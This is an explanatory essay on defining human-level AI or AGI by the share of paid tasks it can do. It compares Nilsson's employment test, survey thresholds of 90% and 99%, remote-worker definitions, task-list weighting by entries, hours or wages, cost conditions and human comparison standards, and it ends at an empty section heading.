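# Defining human-level AI by the share of paid work it can do: 90–99% of tasks, or the work of a remote employee

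## Why forecasters define human-level AI by paid work

Human-level AI is, roughly, artificial intelligence that can do whatever a person can do. Many researchers call it artificial general intelligence (AGI). Attempts to predict its arrival go back at least to 1972, when Donald Michie polled participants in a London lecture series, according to Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). "Whatever a person can do" is too loose to check against events, so forecasters often define human-level AI by paid work instead. Under some definitions, AI reaches human level when it can do 90%, 99% or all of the tasks that people do for pay. Others cover only the jobs that people do entirely through a computer.

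### What a forecast needs before anyone can score it

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2035. In 2035 somebody has to decide whether it happened, and two sensible people could disagree about the same system. AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI, gives several examples. An AI that reproduced one person's behaviour for ten billion dollars a year would be human-level in one sense, but too expensive to replace a worker. If AI took over all hairdressing and gave slightly worse haircuts for far less money, it is unclear whether that should count as human-level. And if a definition required AI to replace people in every economically useful skill, AI would fail it merely because a few diners still preferred human waiters.

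An operational definition states in advance what to observe and which result counts, so that observations could settle whether it has been met. Most predictions of human-level AI have not shared one. AI Impacts had counted around 1,300 public predictions by 2018, and Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, knew of 19 surveys, whose definitions varied. Two of these forecasts may well give dates for different events.

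In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that differing definitions explain some of the disagreement about when human-level AI will arrive, but that much of it remains even when people share both a definition and the data. They also point out that the field has no stock of resolved forecasts, meaning past predictions with known outcomes, against which to check anyone's record; building one requires questions whose outcomes can be determined.

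A forecasting question can have a clear answer and still be a poor measure of how general an AI system is. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) discusses leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tied the declaration of AGI to $100 billion in profits. An accountant could check whether that target had been met, but a company might reach it with fairly narrow software, or build a very general system and lose money on it.

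Chess also proved a poor test of human-level AI. In 1958 Allen Newell and colleagues thought a successful chess machine would reach the core of human intellectual endeavour, and as late as 1976 the statistician I. J. Good thought a grandmaster-strength program would be just short of machine "ultra-intelligence". Machines surpassed the best human players in the late 1990s, but human-level AI did not follow, which *What is AGI?* (2013), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents as a lesson in humility. The Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation, has also proved a poor measure. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, observe that in practice it often shows how easily people are fooled, and that modern language models already pass some versions of it.

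### Nilsson's employment test

In the 2005 article *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, proposed replacing the Turing test with what Nilsson called the employment test. To pass, AI programs must be able to perform the jobs that people ordinarily perform. The influential part of the proposal was its measure of partial success. In a passage that the Foresight Institute reprints, Nilsson suggested measuring progress by the "fraction of these jobs that can be acceptably performed by machines". Later definitions that set a threshold of 90% or 99% have the same form.

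Nilsson's sample list of jobs includes meeting planner, dishwasher, computer programmer, roofer's helper, paralegal, home health aide, and marriage and family counsellor. It comes from America's Job Bank, which held more than 1,500 jobs, according to Nilsson's 2008 lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*. Nilsson expected colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all of those jobs, and asked in reply what else they thought "human-level" meant, since "humans do all of those things."

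The test is attractive mainly because the jobs it covers are so varied. A clever trick might get a program through chess or half an hour of chat, but it is hard to think of one that would let it do the work of both a paralegal and a roofer's helper. A large enough collection of separate tricks might pass, but Nilsson argued for general-purpose systems that can learn any of thousands of jobs rather than a special-purpose machine for each.

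Nilsson also softened the requirement within the article. At first, programs had to perform the jobs. Later, as MIRI notes, Nilsson settled for testing "whether or not we have the capability to automate them", partly because many present jobs will probably vanish anyway, as buggy-whip making did. Almost every later definition keeps this distinction between work that AI could do (*automatable*) and work that it actually does (*automated*).

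Other researchers adopted the idea because they lacked a better one. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and ten colleagues (2012) took as their goal Nilsson's statement that human-level AI would imply the automation of most tasks people perform for pay. They thought human intelligence varies so much in kind that a fine-grained general measure was practically impossible, and that a pragmatic high-level goal was the best the field could agree on. MIRI also leaned towards this definition and sketched a concrete test, which would use a standard list of economically important jobs and a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for a US commercial driver's licence. MIRI's post concedes that probably no single human could pass every exam. The name "human-level" is therefore slightly odd, since a machine that passed them all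 would be well beyond any one person.

Defining human-level AI by paid work also leaves out some abilities. Morris and colleagues grant that economic value is a possible measure, but they doubt that it captures all of intelligence, since artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no well-defined price. This omission is tolerable for a forecaster who wants to know when AI might upend the labour market, but more serious for anyone interested in intelligence itself.

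### From the employment test to the 90% definition

Surveys of AI researchers turned the idea into questions that respondents could answer with a date. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey that defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The survey asked respondents to ignore any intrinsic advantage of being human, such as acceptability as a juror, and to think about feasibility, not adoption.

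Two years later OpenAI published a charter that defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a mission statement, and it would make a poor forecasting question as it stands. "Most" might mean 51% or 95%. "Humans" might mean the best human at a task, a random one or an average one, an ambiguity that Fletcher and Khan criticize in company definitions generally. Sarma and colleagues still define AGI along similar lines. OpenAI's own 2026 principles put less weight on AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

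Zhang and colleagues gave a more detailed definition in a survey of machine-learning researchers in late 2019. They defined *human-level* machine intelligence (also abbreviated HLMI) as the point when machines can "collectively" do almost all economically relevant tasks, meaning more than 90% of them, and can do each one better than the typical (median) person who was doing it for pay in 2019. In a note, they defined the economically relevant tasks as all those in O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of occupations and their tasks. They asked respondents to ignore tasks that law or custom reserves for humans, such as jury service.

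A definition that states a percentage of economically relevant tasks is a task-share definition, and the percentage is its threshold. Morris and colleagues raise two questions about definitions of AGI, "what tasks?" and "which people?", and the 2019 wording answers both. But it drops Nilsson's preference for general-purpose systems, because "collectively" means that a thousand narrow programs could meet the threshold between them.

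The wording also keeps Nilsson's "could" rather than "does", which makes it harder to judge whether the milestone has been reached. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem for smaller milestones in the same survey, such as assembling any LEGO set. The 2016 survey had counted a milestone as feasible once a top laboratory could reach it within a year if it chose to. Zhang and colleagues instead required a milestone to be "achieved and made public", because that is easier to judge. By 2022, for example, no program had beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, and the researchers could not say whether this was beyond the technology or whether no large laboratory had tried. They still defined human-level machine intelligence by ability, so a similar dispute could arise over any task on the list that nobody has tried to automate.

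### One job, 28 tasks

A job is a bundle of tasks that an employer hires one person to handle. Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks are an example. Roughly 1.6 million people in the United States held this job in 2024, and the median annual wage was $50,670 in 2025. O\*NET OnLine's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* lists 28 tasks for it, including reconciling bank transactions, processing payroll, completing tax forms, preparing trial balances, receiving and banking cash and cheques, and general office duties such as filing and answering the telephone.

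Imagine an AI system that can do everything on the list except bank the cash and do the general office duties. It can do 26 of the 28 tasks, or about 93%. Within this one occupation, that clears a 90% threshold. It does not clear 99%, and neither would 27 tasks out of 28, which is only 96%; on a list this short, 99% means everything. Meanwhile the employer still needs somebody to take the cash to the bank, so the job as a whole is not automatable even though 93% of its tasks are. (The 2019 definition pools tasks across the economy. AI could meet it while doing all of a bookkeeper's tasks and rather few of a roofer's.)

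*The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) makes the same point about radiologists. AI may read mammograms better than a radiologist does, but O\*NET lists 26 other tasks for the occupation, including comforting an anxious patient and coordinating a care plan with other doctors. In earlier work with Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock, Brynjolfsson looked at 950 occupations and found many where machine learning could take on some tasks, but none where it could take on all of them. Those judgements concern an older generation of AI, but the difference between doing some of a job's tasks and doing the whole job applies to any generation.

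If an AI system runs payroll better than the median clerk of 2019, but the owner of a small firm prefers to keep the clerk, payroll is automatable but not automated at that firm. Morris and colleagues argue that definitions should rest on what a system could do, since legal, social and ethical obstacles can delay deployment for reasons unrelated to its abilities. That seems right, but it means that employment figures alone are not enough to tell whether AI has reached the threshold. AI could have reached it even if 1.6 million bookkeepers still had jobs.

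### Stricter thresholds and narrower work

The 99% variant comes from a 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who avoided the term AGI and set thresholds of 50%, 90% and 99% of the tasks that humans currently do for pay. For the 90% and 99% thresholds, they also distinguished between narrow systems working collectively and a single broadly capable system, a distinction that mattered to Nilsson.

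A remote-worker definition covers only work that can be done remotely. This could include much of a bookkeeper's work, but it excludes the dishwashers and roofers' helpers on Nilsson's list. In the dialogue *AI Timelines* (2023), the forecasters Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil used this kind of definition when they gave dates for when "99% of currently fully remote jobs will be automatable".

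| Definition | Work covered | Percentage | Human comparison | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment test, Nilsson, 2005 | Jobs that people ordinarily perform | No threshold; progress is the fraction of jobs | "Acceptably" performed | None stated |
| High-level machine intelligence, Grace and colleagues, 2016 survey | Every task, ignoring intrinsic advantages of being human | 100% | Better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers |
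| AGI, OpenAI charter, 2018 | Economically valuable work | "Most" | Outperforms humans | None stated |
| Task shares, Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 survey | Tasks that humans currently do for pay | 50%, 90% or 99% | At or above a typical human | None stated |
| Human-level machine intelligence, Zhang and colleagues, 2019 survey | O\*NET tasks, except those reserved for humans | Over 90% | Better than the median person paid for the task in 2019 | None stated |
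| Remote-worker definition, *AI Timelines*, 2023 | Jobs that are now fully remote | 99% | None in the headline question | None in the headline question |

Only the 2016 survey's definition includes a cost condition. A system that did every O\*NET task superbly for ten billion dollars a year would satisfy the literal 2019 wording, but no employer would want it. AI Impacts thinks definitions with and without a cost condition are both useful. Human-level AI at any cost matters for concerns about how people will react to it, or what such a system might do by illicit means. But the AI has to be about as cheap as a person to replace workers or cause very fast economic growth.

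The percentages are hard to compare because they use different units. Nilsson and the 2023 dialogue count jobs, the surveys count tasks, and OpenAI's charter refers to "work", which could mean either. Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, weights jobs by money in his "Economic Turing Test", which Fletcher and Khan describe. An AI agent passes the test for a job if it does the work and gets hired without revealing that it is an AI, and the threshold is 50% of "money-weighted" jobs. A well-paid occupation therefore counts for more than a poorly paid one of the same size, whereas the 2019 wording gives no weights.

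## What the percentage is a percentage of

"90% of tasks" has no definite meaning until someone lists the tasks and decides how much each counts. Two forecasters could agree about everything an AI system can do and still disagree about whether it does 90% of tasks, if one counts the tasks on a list and the other counts hours of work.

### Entries, hours or wages

In a toy economy with 100 listed tasks, people do 80 at a desk and 20 with their hands. The hand tasks, such as driving, cleaning and bricklaying, take up 60% of working hours, and the desk tasks take up the other 40%. But desk work pays more per hour, so it brings in 60% of wages.

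| | Listed tasks | Hours per week | Wages per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk work | 80 | 400 | $18,000 |
| Hand work | 20 | 600 | $12,000 |
| Score of an AI that does all the desk work and nothing else | 80% | 40% | 60% |

Measured by number of tasks or by wages, this AI passes a 50% threshold, but measured by hours it fails. It fails a 90% threshold on all three measures. Each hand task makes up 1% of the list, 3% of the hours and 2% of the wages. To get past 90%, the AI would need to do 11 more hand tasks measured by number, 16 measured by wages, and 17, nearly all of them, measured by hours.

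The 2019 definition by Zhang and colleagues gives no weights, so on a literal reading each O\*NET entry counts once. A recent version of O\*NET has 18,796 entries across 923 occupations, according to Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) in *Who Counts as Exposed?* An AI could fail at 1,879 of those entries and still pass the 90% threshold. That is enough to leave out about 90 occupations with an average number of entries, and the definition allows these to be the occupations that employ the most people. An occupation's influence on the score depends on how many entries it has. Bookkeeping clerks have 28 and economists have 13, according to *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025), so bookkeeping counts about twice as much as economics, regardless of how many people work in each.

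Weighting by hours fixes this, but O\*NET asks workers how often they do a task, not how long it takes each time. Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating time spent on work tasks*, estimated the missing durations. They gave a language model pairs of tasks from the same occupation and asked which takes longer to do once. They then solved for durations that fit the resulting ranking as closely as possible and, multiplied by the task frequencies, added up to a seven-hour day. As a check, they asked 10 or 11 workers in each of five occupations to rank their own tasks. The model's rankings correlated with the workers' at between 0.50 and 0.66 (1 would mean the same order), about as well as a typical worker agreed with the group. This supports the order of the durations more than the hours themselves, so the results are best read as rough estimates.

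Even rough estimates of the time each task takes change the results a good deal. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues applied them to a common measure of AI "exposure", which asks whether a language model could cut the time a task takes by about half. Halving the time is a lower bar than doing the task, so these figures show the effect of the weights, not how close AI is to any threshold. When minor tasks get half weight, 44% of massage therapists' tasks are exposed, but these tasks, such as drawing up treatment plans and keeping records, take only 16% of their working time. For forest and conservation workers, the figure falls from 29% of tasks to about 4% of time. For actuaries it rises from 37% to 89%, because a few long analytical tasks fill most of the day, while the task list also includes many brief ones, such as explaining contract changes to customers. Of the 25 most exposed occupations,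 11 drop off the list when hours replace the usual weights, including bookkeeping clerks, and economists are among those that take their place.

Weighting tasks by wages takes account of what employers pay for the time. Davidson (2023) does something close to this in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asking when AI could do 20% and then 100% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. Value also guides the choice of tasks in *GDPval*, a set of AI tests by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, which covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. But employers pay for whole jobs and don't divide a salary between tasks. The simplest solution is to multiply the hours spent on each task by the worker's hourly pay. This values an hour of an actuary's filing as highly as an hour of risk modelling, although the employer may be paying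 mainly for the modelling.

O\*NET asks workers to rate how important each task is, and some economists weight tasks by those ratings. Barbers rate both sterilizing their instruments and cutting hair as highly important, though they presumably spend far more of the day cutting hair. The right weight depends on what the forecaster wants to know. Weighting by hours is best for estimating how much of people's working time AI could take over, and weighting by wages is best for estimating how much of the payroll. It is harder to think of a use for an unweighted count of tasks.

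### Splitting and merging the entries

The number of entries also depends on how finely the compilers divide the work, so the AI's score by number can change even when the work and the AI stay the same. Suppose the compilers of the toy economy's list split each hand task into four, so that "build a brick wall" becomes mixing the mortar, laying the bricks, checking the level and clearing up. The list now has 160 entries, and the score falls from 80% to 50%. If they instead leave the hand tasks alone and merge the desk tasks in pairs, the list has 60 entries and the score is 67%.

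Real lists differ by much more than this. *Occupational Uniqueness and Wage Growth* (Vestrelli and Fronzetti Colladon, 2026) reports 114,873 task entries in the 1977 edition of the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* and 20,024 in the 2018 version of its successor, O\*NET. The drop partly reflects how the lists divide work, since some entries were merged and others split. The 1977 list had an entry for reading a work order to find the tolerances and the type of coil needed to inspect a tube. O\*NET covers this with a general entry on reading work orders to determine processes, materials and equipment. Conversely, a single 1977 entry on fitting custom equipment to cars matches two in O\*NET, one for finding out what the customer wants and one for installing it.

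Economists are an extreme case. The international classification of occupations, ISCO-08, gives them 12 tasks, one fewer than O\*NET. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* instead extracted tasks from 2,818 vacancies for economists and found 24,048 different ones. Tasks have no natural smallest unit, so they could be split even further. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) treats each O\*NET task as a bundle of far smaller "atomistic" tasks, some easy for machines and some hard. O\*NET's entry on studying economic and statistical data, for example, covers a wide variety of them.

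Weighting by hours or wages removes part of the problem, since four quarters of a 30-hour task still add up to 30 hours. But splitting tasks can still change the AI's score. Suppose that a third of every hand task in the toy economy consists of reading plans and filling in records, which the AI can do. If each task is a single entry, the AI gets no credit for any of the 30 hours. If the compilers list the paperwork separately, the AI gains 10 hours on each of 20 tasks, and its score rises from 40% to 60% by hours and from 60% to 73% by wages. Both lists are accurate, but the coarse one omits useful work that the AI can do, and the fine one may suggest that the AI could replace a third of a bricklayer, who still has to be on site to lay the bricks.

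A task-share definition must therefore specify a task list and its version as well as a percentage. O\*NET is public, but no public list matches Davidson's category, which covers any part of a job that somebody could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does, including the mental work in a plumber's job.

### Work that no entry describes

Task lists are also incomplete. Much of a job consists of fitting tasks together, which includes noticing that a colleague is behind and doing something else first, remembering which client hates the telephone, or knowing whom to ask. People seldom write this down, and often could not if they tried. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues filled seven hours of an eight-hour day with O\*NET tasks and left the last hour for everything else, including unlisted tasks, lunch, breaks and commuting. The seven hours are an assumption, and nobody seems to have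 measured how much work falls outside the list. Mouchel and colleagues also warn that a task that sounds suitable for AI may in practice depend on physical access, on responding in real time or on somebody taking responsibility for the outcome. They try to account for this by attaching six facts about working conditions to every task, such as how much face-to-face discussion the occupation involves.

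Rare tasks cause a different problem when they are on the list, because weighting tasks by hours makes them count for almost nothing. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimate that a dental hygienist cleans deposits from teeth about six times a day and runs a community health clinic about once in a thousand working days. The two tasks count equally if each task has the same weight, but the clinic hardly counts if they are weighted by hours. That seems reasonable for dental hygienists, but much less so for airline pilots. Handling engine failures takes up almost none of a pilot's career, yet it is a large part of the reason for having pilots. An AI could do 99% of a pilot's work by hours and still be unusable without a human pilot beside it.

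These definitions exclude unpaid work by design. Washing and feeding an elderly man counts as an economically relevant task when a home health aide does it, but not when his daughter does. When families start paying for care that relatives used to give, the amount of paid work grows even though nobody is doing anything new. O\*NET also describes jobs in the United States, so a definition that relies on it is of little use for describing work on a smallholding in Malawi. These limits matter little for a forecast about the US labour market, but they restrict what "human-level" can mean when the test is a list of American jobs.

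### The tasks of 1800 and the tasks of today

Every list of tasks is tied to a date. Davidson uses the economy of 2020, and Zhang and colleagues compared AI with people doing tasks in 2019. A fixed list is useful because a judge in 2035 can look it up and work through it, but it becomes outdated as work changes.

How quickly it does so is uncertain. *Artificial Intelligence and Skills* (2026) compares the O\*NET tasks of the same occupations in 2018 and 2022 and finds that about 46% of occupations had some change in their tasks. This could overstate the change, since some of it may be rewording, or understate it, since some occupations with unchanged lists may not have been surveyed again. Job titles can be compared over a longer period. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) cites an estimate by the economist David Autor and colleagues that roughly 60% of Americans employed in 2018, and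 74% of professionals, had job titles that did not exist in 1940. Titles that appeared between 2000 and 2018 accounted for 9.9% of work in 2018. A new title can cover older tasks, but if the 9.9% figure is roughly right for tasks too, a task list from 2000 would have missed about a tenth of the work by 2018, which is as much as a 90% threshold allows AI to miss.

ParrotRobot (2025), in *ParrotRobot's Shortform*, a thread on the discussion forum LessWrong, raises a more basic objection to fixed lists, aimed at the phrase "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's definition of AGI. More than half the people in England once worked in agriculture, so by the tasks of 1800, farm machines might seem to outperform humans at most work. Yet it would be absurd to say that they perform half of what is economically valuable today. ParrotRobot prefers to read the definition as requiring that AI still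 be able to do more than half of the valuable work *after the economy has adjusted*, once people have moved into whatever work the machines left for them. If AI met that standard, wages would make up far less than half of GDP, and the income from AI more than half.

Another user, robo, replied that value as measured today is more informative. Suppose someone in 1800 could telephone 2025 to find out how much mechanized farming will matter. If they asked what share of the economy is devoted to farm equipment, they would hear a tiny number. They would also hear a tiny number for top hats, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the two were equally unimportant. Robo was most worried about a future in which AI that can do any remote job becomes "too cheap to meter" while human manual labor is still valuable.

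The toy economy shows how this could happen. Say the AI takes over all the desk work at a hundredth of the old cost, or $180 a week, and the people who did that work move to hand work at the going rate of $20 an hour. Spending on hand work is now $20,000 a week, so the AI's share of all spending is under 1%, or about 8% if customers respond to the lower price by ordering ten times as much desk work. Measured by the old wages, its share is 60%. The example unrealistically holds the hand workers' wages steady, but it illustrates a standard mechanism called the Baumol effect. When one kind of work becomes much more productive, its share of spending tends to shrink, and work that has not improved takes up more of the total. Davidson expects the same to happen to tasks that AI automates, but also acknowledges that the economy has no fixed set of tasks, since new ones keep appearing and AI will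 add to them.

ParrotRobot replied that people in robo's future would not say "we have AGI", because they could see that AI couldn't do most of what humans were then doing. With a fixed list, AGI could also arrive without anybody noticing. If ordinary software gradually took over half of today's tasks over 50 years, it would meet the definition, but the change would look like normal economic growth to the people living through it.

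ParrotRobot has a good case about the word "AGI", which suggests a machine that can also do the new kinds of work people move into, as a combine harvester cannot. Robo has the better case about what to measure, since the share of current spending that goes to something can fall towards zero precisely because AI has made it almost free. The farm-machinery objection is also much weaker at higher thresholds. Mechanizing agriculture might have met a 50% threshold on the tasks of 1800, but not one of 90% or 99%, which would have required machines for weaving, cooking, teaching and keeping accounts as well. Forecasters can address the worry about gradual change by estimating how long AI takes to get from one percentage to another on the same list. Davidson's model does this for 20% and 100%, and its median estimate in 2023 was about three years.

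A worse problem with moving lists is that AI may never complete them. Suppose the list contains only the tasks that people are still paid to do. Whenever employers automate a task, it leaves the list, and whatever people do next joins it. If employers automated every task as soon as they could, AI would score close to zero until the last tasks were automated. The remaining tasks might also be ones that customers want a person to do, and no improvement in AI would remove those. ParrotRobot's version avoids the first of these problems by counting the work that AI does as well as the work left to people, but as the toy economy shows, AI's part can shrink to almost nothing when measured in money.

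The fixed list is therefore the better choice for a question that somebody has to resolve, as long as everyone remembers what the answer means. "AI can do 90% of the work of 2025, by hours" is a claim about the work people did in 2025, and it leaves open what people will do afterwards and whether AI could do that too.

### Whose idea of value

A different objection concerns the phrase "economically valuable" itself. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that every definition of human-level AI depends on somebody's view of what is worthwhile. Intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "health" does. They say that defining AGI by economically valuable work assumes other work has less value, and they find similar values in Nilsson's employment test. In their view, leaving out physical tasks is also a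 normative choice, because it ranks the mental above the physical. They do not regard such choices as mistakes, but they object that AI companies and researchers tend to present them as technical matters, when they are political and social questions on which many more people should have a say.

The toy AI scores 40% or 60% depending on whether an hour of cleaning is weighted the same as an hour of accountancy, and more data would not settle which weighting is right. Counting list entries instead is no more neutral, because it leaves the decision to whoever wrote the list. Mouchel and colleagues faced a similar problem when building an index of AI exposure, because they had to decide how much credit to give a task that AI could speed up only with additional software that does not exist yet. With half credit, their index counts fewer exposed workers than a widely used benchmark from 2023, and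 with no credit it counts more.

Forecasters can easily answer part of the objection by saying "paid" instead of "valuable". Whether people do a task for pay is a matter of fact, and forecasters can use that test without believing that a hedge fund does more good than a mother. They still need to defend their choice to forecast paid work.

### Testing abilities instead

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses mental abilities instead of paid work. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten areas, including mathematics, working memory, visual processing and speed, each worth 10% of the total score. The areas are based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. GPT-4, from 2023, scored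 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and none for storing new long-term memories.

This approach avoids several problems with task lists. The abilities it tests, such as remembering a story or rotating a shape, don't change when the economy does, so farm machines would score zero now, as they would have in 1800. Nobody has to decide what an hour of cleaning is worth. The weights are still a choice, and Hendrycks and colleagues made them equal to reward breadth. An AI with perfect marks in nine areas and none in long-term memory storage would score 90%, even though it couldn't retain what it learned at work from one day to the next.

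Mental tests have also been criticized for hidden values. A year earlier, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues had reviewed the long dispute over human intelligence testing. Critics have called the tests racist and ableist, and also circular, because "intelligence" comes to mean whatever the tests measure. They also doubt factor analysis, the statistical method that groups test results under common abilities, because different causal explanations can fit the same pattern of scores. The dispute is mostly about a single general factor of intelligence, which Hendrycks and colleagues do not rely on, but the theory they use also came out of factor analysis.

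The main defence of using paid work is that it tracks the consequences people care about. About half of the world's roughly $100 trillion GDP goes to labour, so by Davidson's rough calculation, AI that could take over a fifth of that work would be worth about $10 trillion a year. A score for working memory can't be converted into money or jobs in this way. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this. They describe their subject as human-level AI, not "economy-level AI", and say that their score does not directly predict automation.

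The reply works much better if the percentage is measured in hours or wages than in entries, because the number of entries has no particular connection with anyone's livelihood. It also covers only the effects that come through the labour market. Davidson notes that the economic model cannot directly predict when AI will become superhuman at persuasion or deception, though such abilities may well arrive around the same time as the economic ones.

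## Which human, at what price, and what "able to" means

Forecasters who have a weighted list of tasks still have to decide when an AI system counts as able to do one of them. For example, payroll is one of the bookkeeping clerk's 28 tasks. One system might run payroll better than most people but worse than most clerks. Another might match a clerk at ten times the price, and a third might get payroll right in 19 months out of 20. Most definitions leave unclear which of these systems can "do payroll".

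### The human comparison

The lowest standard is to match a random adult. Most adults have never run a payroll, so software that does it badly could still do it better than they would. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?* (2026), objects that this comparison isn't very interesting, because employers hire specialists for most jobs. Morris and colleagues compare AI only with adults who have the relevant skill, so they would judge a system's written English against people who are literate and fluent in English. They call a system "competent" if it reaches the 50th percentile of these adults on most non-physical tasks, "expert" at the 90th and "exceptional" at the 99th.

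The median worker paid for a task, the standard that Zhang and colleagues used, can be a higher bar than the median person with the skill. Most adults can drive, for example, but few drive lorries for a living. The 90th-percentile professional, the standard in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), is a higher bar still. Todd describes a milestone from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that requires AI to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Cunningham's *Taking AGI Literally* (2026) goes further and requires AI that can do anything that some person can do, however obscure, with robots for the manual work. No human meets a standard like that, and Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* points out that only a large collection of top experts would have such abilities between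 them.

Even the median is a harder standard than it sounds when AI has to meet it task by task. Suppose clerks' skills at the 28 bookkeeping tasks were unrelated, so that a clerk who was good at payroll was no more likely than anyone else to be good at filing. To exceed 90%, a clerk would have to beat the median at 26 or more of the tasks, and only about two of the 1.6 million clerks in the United States would manage it. Real skills tend to go together, so more clerks would pass, but probably still a small minority. AI Impacts expects the first AI that matches people at every skill to be far better than people at many of them. It considers a looser standard, "competitive with a human", under which strengths could make up for gaps, but finds this hard to define, since some companies will already pay more for a microscope than for a worker.

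The choice of percentile matters more when workers differ more in skill. The best clerk is probably not much better than a typical one at banking cheques, but the best trial lawyers may be far better than typical ones. For many tasks, nobody has measured how much workers differ. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) says that existing efforts to measure AI lack robust comparisons with human performance.

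The human's tools and the date of the comparison matter too. A reader's comment on Todd's essay notes that a mathematician is far more capable with pencil and paper than without, and still more capable with mathematical software. Zhang and colleagues specified people doing the task "in 2019", which implies the tools of 2019. Without a date, the standard rises as AI improves, because the human can use AI too. If a clerk's AI assistant does nearly all the work and the clerk corrects its occasional mistakes, the assistant alone may never outperform the clerk using it, however good it becomes.

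People can agree on which human to compare AI with and still disagree about whether it is AGI, so "better than a human" is unclear unless the tasks are specified as well as the human. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examines the claim that AI systems were already AGI by 2025 because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues also use a well-educated adult, but they require AI to match that adult across all ten areas of cognition, and the systems they tested did not.

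### The price

AI might be able to do a job for a worker's wage soon after it can do the job at all, or much later. AI Impacts noted that few AI applications cost more than ten times as much to run as a person, which suggests a short delay, but that an early human-level system might cost thousands of times as much. It concluded that nobody could usefully estimate the delay.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) shows how much a price condition can matter. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote it for a contest that defined AGI as AI that people could "quickly and affordably" train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks "at roughly human cost or less". They took this to mean under $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person's work. Of the ten steps they said all had to happen by 2043, they gave meeting this cost limit the lowest chance,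 16%.

They estimated that computer hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the human brain and expected it to improve by a factor of 100 at most within 15 years. Hardware would then still be a thousand times too expensive, so AI would have to work with about a thousandth of the brain's computation. They were very unsure how much computation AI needs, and their range of estimates implies roughly a one-in-six chance that this would be enough. Multiplying all ten probabilities gives 0.4%, while leaving out the price step gives 2.5%. The comparison with the brain is debatable, since payroll software needs far less computation than a brain, but the example shows that a price condition can change a forecast sixfold.

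A fixed price is also closer to human cost in some occupations than in others. The median bookkeeping clerk earns about $24 an hour, so $25 is close to human cost for bookkeeping, but well below it for surgery and above it for washing dishes. Setting the price relative to the wage for each task avoids this, and forecasters can then choose the ratio. Todd's version for remote work requires AI to cost no more than a skilled human, while the Forecasting Research Institute allows up to five times the cost of human labour, or about $120 an hour for a bookkeeper.

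### How many systems, and how much help

Suppose two AI systems can each do 80 tasks out of 100, and 65 of those are tasks both can do. Neither system reaches 90%, but together they can do 95 tasks. They would pass under the 2019 wording, which lets machines meet the threshold "collectively", but fail under a definition that requires a single system to meet it.

Whether AI is a single general system or a collection of narrow programs matters most when work changes. Togelius (2024), in *On the "economic definition" of AGI*, argues, much as ParrotRobot does, that people move into new work when machines take over valuable work. A single general system might learn the new work, but a collection of programs each built for one of today's tasks would be no use for it. For a forecast about today's tasks, though, it makes little difference to an employer whether one program or thirty do the bookkeeping.

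Counting systems can also be hard. A company might use the same underlying model for all 28 bookkeeping tasks, but give it different instructions, software and extra training for each. Whether that counts as one system or 28 depends mostly on how "system" is defined. A more useful condition would limit how much preparation is allowed for each task.

Some of that preparation is software around the model, often called scaffolding, which lets it use tools and work through many steps. Todd doubts that AI already has the raw intelligence for AGI and only needs the right scaffolding, but also argues that building the scaffolding is a big part of the challenge, so if nobody has built it, AGI has not arrived. Training time matters too. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave only a 40% chance to AI learning faster than humans by 2043, because people need years or decades to learn many skills. AI can probably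 do far more if engineers may spend five years and a billion dollars on each task than if it gets the few weeks of training that a new clerk gets, and the 2019 wording would permit either.

How much supervision the AI gets is just as important. The 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues specified "unaided machines", which seems to rule out having a person check the results. But even a human clerk needs instructions. A sensible rule might allow the AI the instructions and answers to questions that a new employee would get, and add the cost of any further help to its price.

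### Work reserved for people

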